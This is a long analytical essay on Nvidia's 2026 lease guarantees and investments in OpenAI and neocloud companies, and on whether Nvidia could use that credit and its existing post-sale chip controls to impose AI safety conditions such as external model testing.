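The exclusivity clause is an encouraging precedent for a safety condition, because Nvidia got OpenAI and its landlord, SB Energy, to accept a two-decade restriction on what they may install in exchange for credit. The same document bars them from changing the project's contracts without Nvidia's written consent. This gives Nvidia a direct say in the agreement between a lab and the company that houses its chips, which it doesn't have under an ordinary cloud rental. But Nvidia can only refuse changes, not demand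 them, so it could ask for a safety clause only when OpenAI or SB Energy wanted to amend something.

Nvidia has a better opportunity with the rest of the campus. OpenAI plans to use 8 gigawatts there, and Nvidia can choose whether to guarantee about 3.8 gigawatts more. It could make that guarantee conditional on outside testing of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI might find another guarantor, perhaps a rival chip company that wanted its own exclusive site, so Nvidia would have to weigh the condition against the chip sales it could lose.

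Nvidia had apparently considered a larger commitment. Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia scaled back its part in the Ohio lease in August, after Kress became skeptical of the deal. Dina doesn't give the original amount, but a reduction from all 8 gigawatts to 4.25, with an option on the rest, would fit the announcement. At the same rate per gigawatt, guaranteeing the whole site would have come to almost $200 billion. The $105 billion is the figure after the cut, because Nvidia still reported it for October.

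### Four totals that don't match

Press reports in late 2026 variously put Nvidia's support for its customers at $36 billion, $118 billion, more than $170 billion and more than $500 billion. All four figures are real, but they cover different promises, and some overlap.

The $36 billion in the July filing is what Nvidia would pay neoclouds for computing capacity if they found no other customers for it. None of it is due before February 2027. The total probably excludes Nvidia's $6.3 billion agreement with CoreWeave, which predates the new program. Nvidia separately listed $29 billion in cloud rentals for its own research, which may include older agreements to take unsold capacity.

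The $118 billion is the most that Nvidia could owe under its guarantees as of October 25, 2026. A quarter earlier, the maximum was $108.5 billion, of which $105 billion was for OpenAI's leases and $3.5 billion was for neoclouds' leases. The neoclouds had put $712 million in escrow, which Nvidia can draw on if they default. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the total rose by $9.5 billion while OpenAI's part stayed the same, so the guarantees for everyone else must have grown to about $13 billion. Nvidia hadn't paid anything under the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), but this is mildly reassuring at best because most of them hadn't started.

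The third total comes from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. The headline is a little misleading, because the July filing supports only about $60 billion for neoclouds and other third parties, including $20 billion in data-center leases that Nvidia signed itself and expects to pass on to others. Only the OpenAI guarantee is large enough to explain the gap. Adding it gives $164.5 billion, and a few share purchases would bring the sum to $170 billion. Using October's guarantees instead of July's brings the sum to $174 billion before any shares are counted.

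In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several large investment firms, which would raise more than $500 billion over time to finance AI data centers. The firms would provide the funds and judge the risks themselves. Nvidia may choose to give some projects limited residual-value support, a promise to cover part of the loss if used equipment is worth less than expected. For example, if a lender expected to sell a cluster's chips for $300 million after five years but got only $200 million, Nvidia would pay some of the $100 million difference. According to the filing, the memorandums may never become binding agreements.

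| Amount | Date | What it includes | When Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | July 2026 | Minimum income promised to neoclouds | If they can't rent out their capacity |
| $20 billion | July 2026 | Data-center leases that Nvidia signed for others | If it can't pass the leases on |
| $118 billion, a ceiling | October 2026 | Lease guarantees, including up to $105 billion for OpenAI | If a tenant defaults |
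| More than $170 billion, a press total | October 2026 | Probably all of the above and some shares | Depends on the item |
| More than $500 billion, a target | August 2026 | Outside investors' money | Only for projects it agrees to support |

Nvidia could probably afford even a bad outcome. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion in cash in the six months to July 2026, and it would owe the $105 billion over two decades. Timing is a more serious problem, because neoclouds and labs are most likely to default together, in years when Nvidia is also selling fewer chips.

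The totals are also a poor measure of Nvidia's leverage over its customers. Once Nvidia has signed a guarantee, the landlord can enforce it regardless of Nvidia's view of the tenant's safety tests. Nvidia's bargaining power lies in support it hasn't yet promised, such as backing for the second part of the Ohio campus, and none of the four figures measures that.

### The retreat of 2026

About a month after the July announcement, Huang and Kress were questioning the return on some of the deals, according to the *Journal*'s reporting in Dina. Huang asked his staff for a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worth the risk. Nvidia reduced its part in the Ohio lease, and by the end of August it had paused some deals still under negotiation.

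In October, Huang told neocloud executives to make their customers pay upfront, at the same Berlin meeting where he said he could give the capacity to Musk. A neocloud that collects enough in advance needs less debt and perhaps no backstop. Some could already demand upfront payment in July. But if neoclouds followed the advice, startups without the cash to pay upfront would not get the access that Nvidia had promised to open up.

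The reported pullback is hard to see in Nvidia's accounts. Its guarantees grew by $9.5 billion between July and October, and it kept buying shares. The *Journal* counted a record 129 venture deals that Nvidia joined over the past year, compared with 49 in 2023. The reports could still be right, because agreements take months to negotiate and Nvidia may have signed some before the pause or honored earlier promises. A real reduction would show up first in the backstops Nvidia reports for the quarters after October.

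Huang's resignation on November 12 made partners more pessimistic. Kress, who became interim chief executive, had been wary of some of his deals, and the *Journal* reported three days later that startups counting on Nvidia's support expected an even larger cutback. She was more measured in public, saying with the November results that Nvidia would have to pay only if its partners defaulted and that it would remain selective about future financing.

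The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and Kress went back to serving only as finance chief. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candor, but that independent directors would continue to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The announcement didn't mention financing. Little is publicly known about what partners expected after his return. They had some reason to hope for better terms, since Huang had made the deals that Kress disliked. But he had also begun the retreat himself, and in Berlin he had advised relying on customers' money.

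The board also created a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Their announced duties cover trade rules and general compliance, so neither has a mandate to review how Nvidia's customers test AI models. Still, if Nvidia adopted a safety condition, a compliance officer would be a natural choice to administer it.

If Nvidia signs fewer financing agreements, it will have fewer chances to include a safety condition, because it can't easily reopen the old ones. But the neoclouds that still need its credit will be competing for less of it, and may accept terms in 2027 that they would have refused in July 2026.

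## How the stakes change what Nvidia gains or loses when a lab stops

When chips are scarce, a lab with no financial ties to Nvidia can stop training at almost no cost to Nvidia, because another customer takes the chips. But Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI that lose value if OpenAI falls behind, and its guarantee of OpenAI's rent could become expensive if OpenAI runs out of money. Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much these ties matter, though some inputs are guesses.

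### What one gigawatt is worth to Nvidia

A simple formula for Nvidia's interest in a training run is:

payoff = profit on the chips + (Nvidia's percentage of the lab × change in the lab's value) − expected loss on guarantees

The estimates below are for one gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity. At the density Nvidia plans for the Ohio campus, a gigawatt would power about 350,000 GPUs, compared with 20,000 in the earlier training run example.

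Nvidia's gross profit on the chips is its sales multiplied by its gross margin. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 post about the Ohio guarantee, puts one generation of equipment for 4.25 gigawatts at $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and buildings, which leaves a similar $33 billion to $45 billion for the equipment. At $40 billion in sales per gigawatt and a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia's gross profit is about $30 billion per gigawatt.

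Nvidia earns its chip profit by selling the chips, whatever the lab does with them. If OpenAI stops a run on installed chips, Nvidia has already made its profit on them. A pause reduces chip profit only if it affects the next order.

Nvidia owns about 3.5% of OpenAI. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, that stake would be worth about $44 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the stake would lose about $4.4 billion in value.

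Nvidia's expected loss on the guarantee is the chance that OpenAI defaults, multiplied by what Nvidia would then owe. Nvidia would owe at most $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts, or about $24.7 billion per gigawatt. It may owe less, because it pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for each lease and whatever a new tenant or a sale brings in, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), a close reading of the filing that announced the deal. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but Nvidia would need the money when OpenAI had already failed to pay its rent.

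The filing omits the guaranteed minimum values, and it doesn't specify whether the ceiling applies before or after money from a new tenant. The examples here assume that Nvidia would pay half the ceiling, or about $12 billion per gigawatt.

### Three pauses

Suppose OpenAI is about to take a gigawatt of new chips when it stops its large training runs for six months. In a shortage or a surplus, its value falls by 10% and its chance of default rises by two percentage points. If it defaults, its shares become worthless. These assumptions are invented, and they give the following losses for Nvidia:

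| Nvidia's loss | Pause in a shortage | Pause in a surplus | Pause that causes a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on chips | $0 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| OpenAI shares | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $44 billion |
| Guarantee | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $4.6 billion | About $35 billion | $86 billion |

In a shortage, the next buyer takes the chips, so almost all of Nvidia's loss is on its shares. Nvidia could afford the $4.6 billion loss, which is 7% of the $65.3 billion in net income it reported for the October 2026 quarter. But it would have lost nothing without the shares and the guarantee. The stakes therefore give Nvidia a reason to oppose a pause just when its control of supply gives it the most power over labs.

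The result depends heavily on the assumed fall in OpenAI's value. A 30% fall would cost Nvidia $13 billion. If investors thought the pause was sensible and OpenAI's value didn't change, Nvidia would lose only the $0.2 billion on the guarantee.

In a surplus, the lost chip profit is much larger than the other losses, provided that OpenAI never buys the gigawatt of chips. If OpenAI buys the same chips six months later, the delay in receiving $30 billion costs Nvidia about $1.2 billion at 8% a year, and the shares would again matter more than the chips. If Nvidia has already made the chips and nobody ever buys them, it also loses the $10 billion it spent making them. Nvidia had a smaller loss of this kind in early 2025, when it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market.

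Most real cases would fall between a shortage and a surplus, with other customers taking some of the chips. On these numbers, Nvidia would have to resell about 85% of the gigawatt's chips before the loss on its shares in the lab exceeded the lost chip profit.

A default couldn't trigger the guarantee before 2028, when the first leases are due to start. For a single gigawatt, the shares would be the largest loss, because creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy. The guarantee could cost more once all nine phases are open, since Nvidia might then owe up to $105 billion. Nvidia argues that it could find another tenant because so many companies use its chips. State of AI objects that Nvidia would need that tenant just after the most prominent lab had failed, when lenders would be nervous and other labs might be short of money too. Nobody has had to find a new tenant for an AI campus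 of this size.

A six-month pause alone probably wouldn't bankrupt OpenAI. It could keep selling access to its existing models, although it would still owe rent on the buildings. Bankruptcy is more likely if OpenAI is already short of cash and needs a new model to attract investors. If Nvidia's own safety condition had caused the pause, Nvidia would be paying part of the cost of enforcing it. According to State of AI, the agreement lets Nvidia wait up to a year after a default before choosing a remedy, while it covers certain project costs. That could keep the site going through a six-month pause.

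Nvidia's managers may also worry about the company's own share price. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on November 18, 2026. If investors took OpenAI's pause as a sign of weaker demand everywhere and Nvidia's shares fell by 1%, its shareholders would lose $37 billion, more than the profit on a gigawatt of chips. Even if the fall were an overreaction, managers who own Nvidia stock would have a reason to avoid it.

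### Do the stakes only favor more training?

Nvidia would want OpenAI to keep training even if Nvidia owned no shares in it. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI could need about $600 billion of Nvidia equipment through 2030, if OpenAI carries out its plans and Nvidia supports the rest of the Ohio campus. At the current gross margin, Nvidia would earn about $450 billion in gross profit on that equipment, ten times the value of its OpenAI shares.

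An owner does have one reason for caution that a supplier lacks. If a model causes an accident, an owner loses money if lawsuits follow or customers leave, while a supplier that has already been paid keeps its profit. Suppose a pause would cost OpenAI 10% of its value and an accident would cost it 50%. Shareholders would gain from a pause only if it prevented an accident with more than a 20% chance of happening.

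Nvidia would have the same 20% threshold as OpenAI's other shareholders, because its percentage of any gain is the same as its percentage of any loss. Its shares could make it more cautious than a supplier with no stake, but no more cautious than the lab's other owners. They would give it no reason to prevent harm to outsiders that never reduces OpenAI's value.

The guarantee can make Nvidia more cautious than they are, since Nvidia pays if OpenAI fails but doesn't receive more if OpenAI does well. Suppose the whole campus is open and OpenAI can either pause, which leaves it worth $1.125 trillion, or train a risky model. The risky model has a 90% chance of making OpenAI worth $1.4 trillion and a 10% chance of bankrupting it, so OpenAI's average value is $1.26 trillion. As a shareholder, Nvidia would gain:

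3.5% × ($1,260 billion − $1,125 billion) = $4.7 billion

As a guarantor, Nvidia would have a 10% chance of owing half of $105 billion, an expected loss of $5.3 billion. In a shortage, when it could sell the chips to someone else, Nvidia would slightly prefer the pause, while OpenAI's other shareholders would prefer the risk. In a surplus, a pause would lose Nvidia chip sales, which would easily be enough to make it prefer the risk too.

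Nvidia could lose far more if an accident turned the public against AI in general. Its data-center revenue was running at about $430 billion a year in the October quarter. If new restrictions or canceled projects cut that by 10% for a year, Nvidia would lose about $32 billion in gross profit, whether or not it owned part of any lab. Its dominance in chips therefore gives it a stronger selfish reason to prevent accidents than its stakes in labs do. But to support a particular pause, Nvidia would have to believe that the pause made such a backlash less likely, and its managers would have to weigh that uncertain benefit against sales they could count in the next quarter.

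Nvidia also owns shares in several competing labs. Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's publicized investments in frontier labs at nearly $50 billion. If OpenAI's pause moved $125 billion of value to Anthropic, in which Nvidia owns up to 2.6%, Nvidia would regain up to $3.3 billion of the $4.4 billion it lost on OpenAI. If the value moved to Google instead, Nvidia would recover nothing through these stakes. Owning shares in several labs weakens Nvidia's interest in seeing OpenAI win and makes it less costly for Nvidia if only one lab stops.

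It gives no such protection if all the labs pause together. Kress estimated that the major frontier labs would account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. At the October quarter's rate, that is about $32 billion in sales over six months, and Nvidia would lose $24 billion in gross profit if nobody else wanted the chips. In a shortage, it could sell them to companies that aren't frontier labs and lose little of that profit. Nvidia's shares in the labs might all fall in value at once, but perhaps by less than in a pause by one lab, because no lab would be losing ground to the others.

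### What economic theory predicts

In *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), Joseph Spengler explained one benefit of a supplier owning its customer. If the two companies each add a markup, the final price is higher than the price that would maximize their combined profit, because each ignores the profit that its own markup takes from the other. A supplier that owns its customer takes that profit into account and charges less, so the customer buys more.

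With partial ownership, the supplier takes only part of that profit into account. In the simplest model, with one supplier, one customer and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, a supplier that owns a share *s* of its customer sells it more by this factor:

purchases with the stake ÷ purchases without it = 2 ÷ (2 − *s*)

If the supplier owns the whole customer, *s* is 1 and purchases double. If it owns 3.5%, they rise by 1.8%. OpenAI has committed to or plans to use 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, and 1.8% of that would be about 0.2 gigawatts. The model supports the claim that owning shares increases Nvidia's interest in training, but the predicted effect is very small.

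*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), by Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, distinguishes a financial interest in a company from control over it. The paper is mostly about companies that own parts of their rivals, but the distinction is also useful for understanding Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. That financial interest can change Nvidia's own decisions about prices and deliveries, but it doesn't change OpenAI's decisions about training unless Nvidia also has some control.

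A stake in one customer can also give a supplier a reason to hurt that customer's rivals. If delaying Meta's chips moved $100 billion of value to OpenAI, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would gain $3.5 billion. But the delay would also give Meta, a very large customer, a good reason to buy other chips, so the gain hardly seems worth it.

Rival companies may compete less when they share investors. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that airline tickets cost 3% to 7% more because the same investors owned competing airlines, though other economists have disputed their method. If the theory holds for AI, an investor in several labs has less to gain from a race between them. Nvidia's stakes are small and give it no known control over training, so it probably can't slow such a race as an owner.

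These models leave out much of what matters for a safety condition. The simple model assumes that Nvidia can always make more chips at the same cost, but in a shortage the chips for OpenAI's extra 0.2 gigawatts would have to come from another customer. It also leaves out bankruptcy, guarantees and the effect of one refusal on later orders. Most importantly, standard models treat extra output as a benefit because buyers get more at a lower price, but it could do harm if some of the extra training is dangerous.

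### The argument about circular financing

The formula counts every sale to OpenAI as outside income, but some of the money may have come from Nvidia. Critics of circular financing argue that Nvidia is paying for part of the demand it reports. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a very cynical person could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". He also warned that Nvidia was "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

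Most of Nvidia's growth can't have come from the cash it invested. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to October 2026, when its revenue was $293.6 billion. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, it would have made up only 20% of revenue, and some of it went to suppliers. The Next Web considers criticism of these investments partly unfair because the companies usually have many other customers, but finds it stronger where Nvidia is both a large shareholder in a company and a committed customer of it, as with CoreWeave.

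The cost of a circular deal to Nvidia depends on whether its chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares and OpenAI spends all the money on Nvidia's chips. If those chips had no other buyer, Nvidia has obtained the shares for the $2.5 billion it cost to make the chips. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion. A surplus therefore makes circular deals more tempting and makes Nvidia more reluctant to let a lab stop.

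Nvidia's credit may support more sales than its cash does. Each generation of equipment at the Ohio site would bring in more than Nvidia's guarantee there could cost it. Axios predicted in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) that the deal would revive fears of a circular AI bubble. Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion before scaling it back, according to Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

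In its August post, Nvidia asked whether the guarantee was circular financing and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI has the money, but State of AI points out that the critics were asking whose credit made the lease possible. Nvidia's filing for the July quarter backs the critics on this point. In it, Nvidia explains its support partly by saying that AI clouds and model makers cannot get the long-term contracts and investment-grade financing they need. This suggests that without Nvidia's support, some of the sales would come later or not at all.

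The dispute therefore affects which kind of pause is realistic. If the next customer in the queue can buy only with Nvidia's backing, Nvidia can still replace a lab that stops, but must take on another guarantee.

### The comparison with telecom lending

Critics often compare Nvidia to the companies that sold telecom equipment around 2000. Lucent, then one of the largest, lent money to new phone and internet companies so they could buy its equipment. By 2000 it had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. When investors stopped funding those new companies, many went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

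In October 2026 Nvidia's guarantees and its commitments to neoclouds came to $150 billion, about 36% of the $411 billion in revenue that analysts expected for its fiscal year. That share is larger than Lucent's was, and it grew quickly. Six days before Nvidia announced the Ohio guarantee, a Morgan Stanley analyst had described its direct credit exposure as mostly limited to a couple of smaller neoclouds, according to State of AI.

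Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts. It wrote that it didn't rely on vendor financing to increase revenue, and that its customers paid within about two months instead of over several years. This was a good answer at the time, but the Ohio guarantee came nine months later. By July 2026 Nvidia was also giving some customers with strong credit 90 days to a year to pay.

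Nvidia's position still differs from Lucent's in important ways. Nvidia's promises run for up to 20 years, and it may never have to pay most of them. It also earns plenty of cash, while Lucent's operations brought in little. More than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from hyperscalers, which can pay for their own chips. But telecom companies' optical fiber remained useful for decades after the crash, and today's GPUs will be obsolete much sooner, so a lender that takes over a failed neocloud's chips may not be able to wait for demand to recover.

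Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a company that sent phone calls and data by rooftop radio, are the most relevant to a safety condition. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 and sued Lucent for withholding a promised loan payment. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could report more revenue. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million.

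Lucent's credit gave it power over its customer Winstar, and it used that power to sell more equipment. Nvidia could try to use that kind of power for safety by withholding new credit from a lab that skipped a test. But if the lab then went bankrupt, as Winstar did, Nvidia might also have to pay the rent it had already guaranteed.

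## Conditions Nvidia already puts on who may use its chips

Nvidia has already used its credit, its control of supply and its software licenses to limit who may use its chips after the sale. Any such limit needs the same four parts as a safety condition, so Nvidia's record is the closest thing to a test of whether it could control a lab. Most of the evidence is from the second half of 2026 and comes from reporters' unnamed sources, so the exact wording of the limits is often unknown.

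### Tenant approval in the AI Compute Partnership

On July 1, 2026, Nvidia launched the AI Compute Partnership, its program of backstops with a revenue share. In the announcement, Nvidia described "multi-tenant" data centers and named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run and adapt models for other companies, as examples of the demand it had in mind. It didn't mention that it would approve the tenants.

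In late August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had tried to control who could rent its chips from cloud companies. Nvidia told some of these companies that they could rent only to approved customers, and it signaled that it preferred several smaller AI companies in a cluster to one large one, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). Neither the approval criteria nor a list of approved customers is public. Nvidia could have checked compliance fairly easily, because it needs an account of the rent to collect its share. If a cloud company didn't comply, the obvious sanction was to refuse its next deal.

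Nvidia had commercial reasons for both demands. In the earlier example of a 20,000-GPU cluster, tenants on one-year contracts paid $6.75 per GPU-hour and Nvidia's share came to $215 million in the first year. If a single tenant took the whole cluster for six years at about $4.00, Nvidia would get much less per GPU-hour:

40% × ($4.00 − $3.68) = $0.13

That comes to $22 million in the first year. The gap would shrink later as short-term rents fell. Having several tenants also limits what Nvidia has to pay if one fails. If ten tenants share the cluster equally and one goes bankrupt, Nvidia owes up to $65 million a year for the empty GPUs, compared with $645 million if the only tenant goes bankrupt.

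Some cloud companies objected that they should be free to choose their own customers. Nvidia employees asked how far the company could reasonably go in dictating how customers ran their businesses, and warned that the program might attract antitrust scrutiny, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). Nvidia paused some of the deals in the second half of August, less than two months after the launch, though no regulator had opened an inquiry.

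A spokesperson responded that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." This is compatible with the *Journal*'s report, since Nvidia can pause some deals and still keep the program. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Nvidia had asked to approve tenants. It's unclear which deals Nvidia paused. Sharon AI and Firmus, the two cloud companies named at the launch, haven't said whether theirs were among them.

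The dispute over tenants may not have been the main cause of the pause. Huang and Kress were also questioning the returns on some deals that month, so Nvidia might have paused them even if every cloud company had accepted its terms.

The *Journal*'s account seems to contradict Nishball and colleagues, who wrote in early July that a neocloud with a backstop was "of course free to rent to any other customer they would like". But the *Journal* reported the restriction only for some companies, and Nishball and colleagues expected each neocloud to negotiate its own terms. They may also have been describing the standard financial structure, in which "any other customer" means anyone except Nvidia. Even they thought a six-year contract with one tenant went against the spirit of the program. Most likely, the basic deal left cloud companies free to choose their tenants, but Nvidia told some of them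 during negotiations which tenants it would support. A signed contract would show whether this is right.

Tenant approval is the closest Nvidia has come to a safety condition, because it would have let Nvidia decide which AI developers could use a cluster. Nvidia could have required safety tests for approval as easily as any other condition. But some of these cloud companies resisted tenant approval even though Nvidia was offering them credit they had trouble getting elsewhere. They might object less to a published standard that any lab could meet, since they would still choose among the labs that met it. Nvidia's preference for small tenants would be a problem, though, because frontier labs are large tenants.

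### The 51 percent rule

US export rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so many of them rent the chips from data centers abroad. In early November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (summarized in Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia had not set such a limit before.

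Nvidia's sales departments and regional offices passed the rule on orally, without issuing a document, and it applied to customers everywhere, not only in Asia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) reports that the rule covered only new contracts and that it was unclear whether it was mandatory. An oral rule is easy to introduce and later deny, but a cloud company can't be sure what would count as a breach.

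It is unclear whether the 51% refers to revenue, GPU-hours or installed chips, and a cloud company might pass one of these tests and fail another. Nvidia hasn't published a definition of a Chinese customer, which would have to cover cases like a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. No method of checking compliance or specific penalty for violations is publicly known.

A percentage cap is also a weak limit on training. Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 GPUs and rents 12,000 of them to Chinese companies. It could comply by taking back 2,200, or keep all its Chinese tenants and add about 4,500 GPUs for other customers. A company with 41,000 GPUs could rent 20,000 to a single Chinese lab, enough for the 58-day training run in the earlier example, and still meet the rule. A safety condition would need to limit the size of a training run, whatever share of the cloud company's business it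 represents.

Cloud companies in Asia expected the rule to be expensive. One group in Singapore said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of the *Financial Times* report. The same summary says that in October a set of B300 chips that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China. At those prices, someone who diverted 50 sets would gain about $110 million, so the threat of losing future deliveries would deter them only if they expected to lose more than that.

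Stricter rules replaced the 51% rule within weeks, so nobody will find out how well it would have worked. On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions that also cover data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. By November 26 sellers of Nvidia's chips were telling neoclouds that they would get no GPUs if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC's reporting in Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). The sellers may have been acting on Nvidia's instructions or protecting themselves.

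### The halt on server shipments

The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. A week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment, and it was unclear how long the halt would last (Faisal, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, 2026).

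On December 5, TechPowerUp published a broader report, *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*, citing documents and emails seen by Nikkei Asia. In late November, shortly after Huang's return, Nvidia reportedly ordered an immediate stop to all server shipments. Orders that Nvidia had approved under the old rules would have to go through its trade compliance department again, which usually takes eight weeks or longer. Customers in the affected countries couldn't reapply yet.

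The halt probably didn't stop every shipment. Nvidia's data-center business brought in about $8.3 billion a week in the October quarter, so an eight-week worldwide halt would have delayed roughly $66 billion in sales, and Nvidia would probably have warned investors. On December 6 the Taiwanese server maker Asus said its deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and another, Compal, denied any disruption to its server business, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). The order may have applied only to servers that still needed a new check, or server makers may have interpreted it differently. As of December 6, the evidence was stronger for a halt in the four Asian countries than for a worldwide one, and no end date was known for either.

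Nvidia confirmed a related review in a December 4 notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, saying it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). In the same notice, Nvidia admitted to serious weaknesses in its internal controls. Senior managers hadn't disclosed relationships as the conflict-of-interest policy required, and the company had failed to escalate reports made to its hotline. Those weaknesses would matter for a safety condition too, since warnings about a lab could also go unescalated.

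The halt is the strongest evidence that Nvidia can control its chips after it has sold them. Dell and Supermicro had built the servers and had their own contracts with the buyers, but they reportedly held back the orders within a week of the new rule. Nvidia would need the same kind of cooperation to bind a lab several contracts away. But a halt works only until the server leaves the factory, and Nvidia had no comparable way to recall servers already running.

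Even a temporary halt is a heavy sanction. If a neocloud had tenants waiting for 20,000 GPUs at $6.75 an hour, an eight-week review would cost it $181 million in rent. If Nvidia made safety paperwork part of that review, a lab or cloud company would have good reason to complete the paperwork early.

### Tracking chips after delivery

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time, fewer than would fill one gigawatt of the Ohio campus. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

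Fleet Intelligence uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delay can reveal location because a signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the time it takes a chip to answer sets a limit on how far away it can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

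A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of it. A slow response proves less, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

The tool can show that a chip is still in Singapore, but the cloud company has to check whether a Chinese company is using it over the internet. EconoTimes reported in early December that Bitdeer AI Cloud, for example, had restricted access from internet addresses in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and tightened its identity checks on all customers. The identity checks matter more, because a customer can disguise its internet address.

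The penalty is probably a loss of partner status or supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there must join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Some companies don't seem to mind. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would use the tool if doing so helped customers get approval for GPUs. His main worry was that the new rules would delay honest customers who had already passed background checks. A safety condition might meet less resistance if labs that complied got their chips sooner.

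### Limits in Nvidia's software licenses

Nvidia's oldest condition of this kind concerns GeForce, its line of graphics cards for gamers. In late 2017 it changed the license for the GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Under the new clause, the driver was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for processing blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. Nvidia restricted the software because a buyer owns the card and can normally use it anywhere.

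Nvidia probably wanted to protect sales of its more expensive chips. A top GeForce card cost about $700 at the time, while Nvidia's data-center cards cost several thousand dollars and weren't proportionally faster for many AI jobs. Nvidia publicly explained that GeForce cards weren't designed for constant use in crowded server rooms. The clause worried university researchers, and Nvidia told the press that it didn't mean to prohibit smaller-scale noncommercial research. The license didn't define a data center.

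Nvidia said it would talk to customers whose plans conflicted with the license, and no lawsuit over the clause appears to be public. Online marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod have openly rented out GeForce cards for years. The largest cloud companies have generally stuck to Nvidia's data-center chips, but they might have done so anyway for reliability and support. The clause seems to have mostly affected companies with a reputation or a supply relationship to protect. Those would include frontier labs and their cloud providers, so a safety condition might still work even if it were weakly enforced against small companies.

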